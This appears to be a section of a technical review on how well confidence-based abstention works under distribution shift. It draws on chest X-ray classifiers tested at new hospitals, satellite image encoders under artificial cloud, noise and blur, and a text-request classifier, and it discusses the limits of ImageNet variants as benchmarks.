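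### Chest X-rays at new hospitals

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, trained two networks, a DenseNet-121 and a ViT-B/16, on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They tested both on 21,834 other NIH X-rays, 720 from Stanford and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi.

For each X-ray, a network decides separately whether each of up to 12 findings, such as fluid in the lungs, is present. It flags a finding if the probability exceeds a threshold tuned on NIH images. The confidence score is the distance between the finding's logit and the logit at that threshold. The table shows how well this score separated correct flags from incorrect ones for DenseNet-121.

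| Test hospital | Flags | Share of flags that were right | AUROC of confidence among flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 19,862 | 36% | 0.646 |
| Stanford | 480 | 53% | 0.607 |
| Hanoi | 1,160 | 43% | 0.685 |

The NIH AUROC comes from half of the test patients, because Chapagai and colleagues used the other half to fit combinations of scores.

Confidence ranked the flags about as well at the new hospitals as at the old one, but only modestly well at any of them. The AUROC for flags was far lower than ResNet-50's on clean images and ImageNet-R, which was above 0.8. Part of the difference comes from scoring only flags, which leaves out the easy negative decisions. Among findings that the networks did not flag, AUROC was between 0.70 and 0.84.

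Abstention still helped across the sites, where keeping only the more confident half of the flags lowered the share of false ones by 6 to 14 points. For DenseNet-121 in Hanoi, the share fell from 56.6% to 42.1%, which corresponds to keeping about 336 of the 504 correct flags and 244 of the 656 false ones. A perfect ordering would have kept all 504 correct flags and only 76 false ones, so ordering by confidence achieved about a third of the possible improvement.

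The thresholds for flagging findings transferred much worse than the rankings. At Stanford, DenseNet-121 caught 0.8% of the cases of edema (fluid in the lung tissue), compared with 42.4% at NIH, and 13.6% of enlarged hearts, compared with 40.9%. Its AUROC for both findings was still above 0.82. For some other findings, the networks caught more cases than at NIH. These results are indirect evidence about selective risk because the thresholds were for flagging findings, not for abstaining.

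The hospitals are harder to compare because their labels were made differently. Software extracted the NIH labels from written reports, while panels of radiologists agreed on the labels at the other sites. Some NIH flags counted as false are probably real findings that the reports left out, which would make confidence look less reliable at NIH than it was.

Chapagai and colleagues also tried to improve the confidence score with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a prediction. They measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest and combined this with confidence in a detector fitted at NIH. In Hanoi, the addition lowered DenseNet-121's AUROC by 0.023. Concentration on the chest had been weakly associated with wrong flags at NIH, but in Hanoi it was associated with right ones, so the detector adjusted its scores in the wrong direction. Adding a signal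 to confidence can therefore make it worse under shift, even though Shin and Kim's combination of MSP with feature distances almost never did noticeable harm on the ImageNet sets.

### Satellite images under heavy corruption

Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (*Beyond Accuracy*, 2026) found conditions under which abstention nearly stopped working. They tested 16 image encoders, some trained on satellite or aerial images and others on ordinary photographs. They kept each encoder fixed and trained a linear classifier on its features for each of four collections of satellite and aerial images. They then added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the images at five levels of severity.

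On clean images, withholding the least confident 10% of answers raised accuracy. The gain shrank towards zero as the corruption grew. It turned slightly negative under sensor noise for three overconfident encoders trained on satellite data (OlmoEarth-base, TerraMind and DOFA), and under cloud for a baseline with random, untrained features.

The gain from rejection shrinks partly because accuracy falls, which limits how much even a perfect confidence score can help. If such a score rejects 10% of inputs, all of them errors, accuracy rises from 84% to 93.3%, but only from 15% to 16.7%. Under the strongest sensor noise, average accuracy was 8%, so the largest possible gain was 0.9 points. A slightly negative gain there is weak evidence that the score tends to rank wrong answers above right ones.

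Rescaling the excess AURC to an approximate NAURC gives a better test. The last column shows the NAURC of the invented score whose AUROC stays at 0.80.

| Images | Average accuracy | Largest possible gain | Excess AURC | NAURC | NAURC if sorting stayed the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 84% | 9.3 points | 0.038 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Blur, level 5 | 47% | 5.2 points | 0.148 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
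| Cloud, level 3 | 34% | 3.8 points | 0.187 | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Cloud, level 5 | 15% | 1.7 points | 0.201 | 0.71 | 0.36 |

The calculation is rough because it uses averages over encoders and datasets. But the NAURC rises much faster than the fall in accuracy can explain, so confidence became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Under cloud at level 5, the ordering by confidence was closer to random than to perfect.

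Results on clean images were little help in predicting overconfidence under corruption. Encoders trained on satellite data averaged 84.7% accuracy on clean images and those trained on ordinary photographs averaged 83.9%, with almost equal calibration. Under corruption, the satellite group was more overconfident. About 14% of its predictions were wrong, had a confidence above 0.9 and came from images whose features had moved more than most, compared with about 6% for the other group.

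Lehmann and colleagues suggest that the satellite encoders' features change too little when the image degrades, so the classifier on top does not lower its confidence. The evidence is a correlation across encoders that also differ in design and size. Panopticon's features change similarly little, yet it was the least overconfident encoder.

Temperature scaling did not restore calibration here either. Lehmann and colleagues fitted the temperature on 400 clean images, and scaling changed the satellite group's calibration error under level 3 cloud from 0.400 to 0.403.

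These corruptions are artificial, and the worst are probably harsher than most changes in region or sensor. Lehmann and colleagues cite EarthShift, a benchmark with real changes in place, sensor and date, on which models degraded by roughly 15 to 20 percent. EarthShift measured only accuracy, so how well abstention works under those changes is still unknown.

### Lower coverage or no useful abstention

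Abstention still worked, though usually with fewer answers, when the shift left most of the evidence in the image and confidence fell along with accuracy. The clearest ImageNet example is ResNet-50 on ImageNet-V2, which recovered its clean accuracy by abstaining on about a quarter of the images. Abstention also worked for the X-ray networks, although many false flags remained after they withheld half of their flags. On iWildCam, the risk-coverage trade-off was not noticeably worse for images from new cameras.

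Selective classification came close to failing where accuracy was very low and many errors kept high confidence. Thick cloud can lower accuracy this way by hiding what the classifier needs to see. ImageNet-A does the same to ResNet-50 because it contains only images that ResNet-50 misclassified. In either case, a user who needs a low error rate would have to reject almost everything, and a drop in average confidence may not reveal the problem.

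Abstention can be useful even when accuracy is low. ResNet-50 gets most of ImageNet-R wrong, but its confidence still separates correct answers from wrong ones well. Abstaining therefore helps on this dataset, though it greatly reduces coverage.

The kind of shift also matters. *Available Guardrails* (2026) compared two kinds using a classifier of text requests. When the share of requests outside its known categories rose to 30%, precision under the old policy fell to 0.753. Reweighting with the exact new proportions restored it to 0.935, at 45.5% coverage. When the relation between requests and correct answers changed but the requests looked the same, reweighting had no difference in the requests to correct for. Recalibrating with new labels restored precision to 0.913 under a mild change by roughly halving coverage. At twice that level of change, the recalibrated system abstained on every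 request.

### Limits of the four variants as evidence about deployment

The four variants contain images that people put online, usually because they show something recognisable. Images from wildlife cameras and X-ray machines aren't selected this way, and many are ones that nobody would choose to post. None of the variants specifically tests a new sensor or site. Good abstention on ImageNet-R suggests that a confidence score can remain useful on unfamiliar styles, but it doesn't show how well the score would work after a hospital replaces its scanner.

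Images from one site also tend to share faults. A badly placed camera can cause thousands of similar mistakes, so 40,000 images from a few dozen cameras carry less information than 40,000 unrelated photographs. Testers should resample whole cameras or patients when they compute confidence intervals, and look at results from the worst site as well as the average.

All four variants use ImageNet's classes, and ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-Sketch have equal numbers of images per class. In use, some classes are rare and their frequencies change, which can change selective risk, as can a different mix of easy and hard images. Classifiers tested on the variants also assign one label per image, whereas an X-ray can show several findings, some much more harmful to miss than others.

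All four sets have been publicly available since 2019 or 2020, so published confidence scores and default settings may suit these images better than new ones. Recht and colleagues found little sign of such overfitting to the original ImageNet test set, but they measured accuracy. Their result doesn't show whether repeated comparisons of confidence scores on the same four sets have favoured scores that happen to do well on them.
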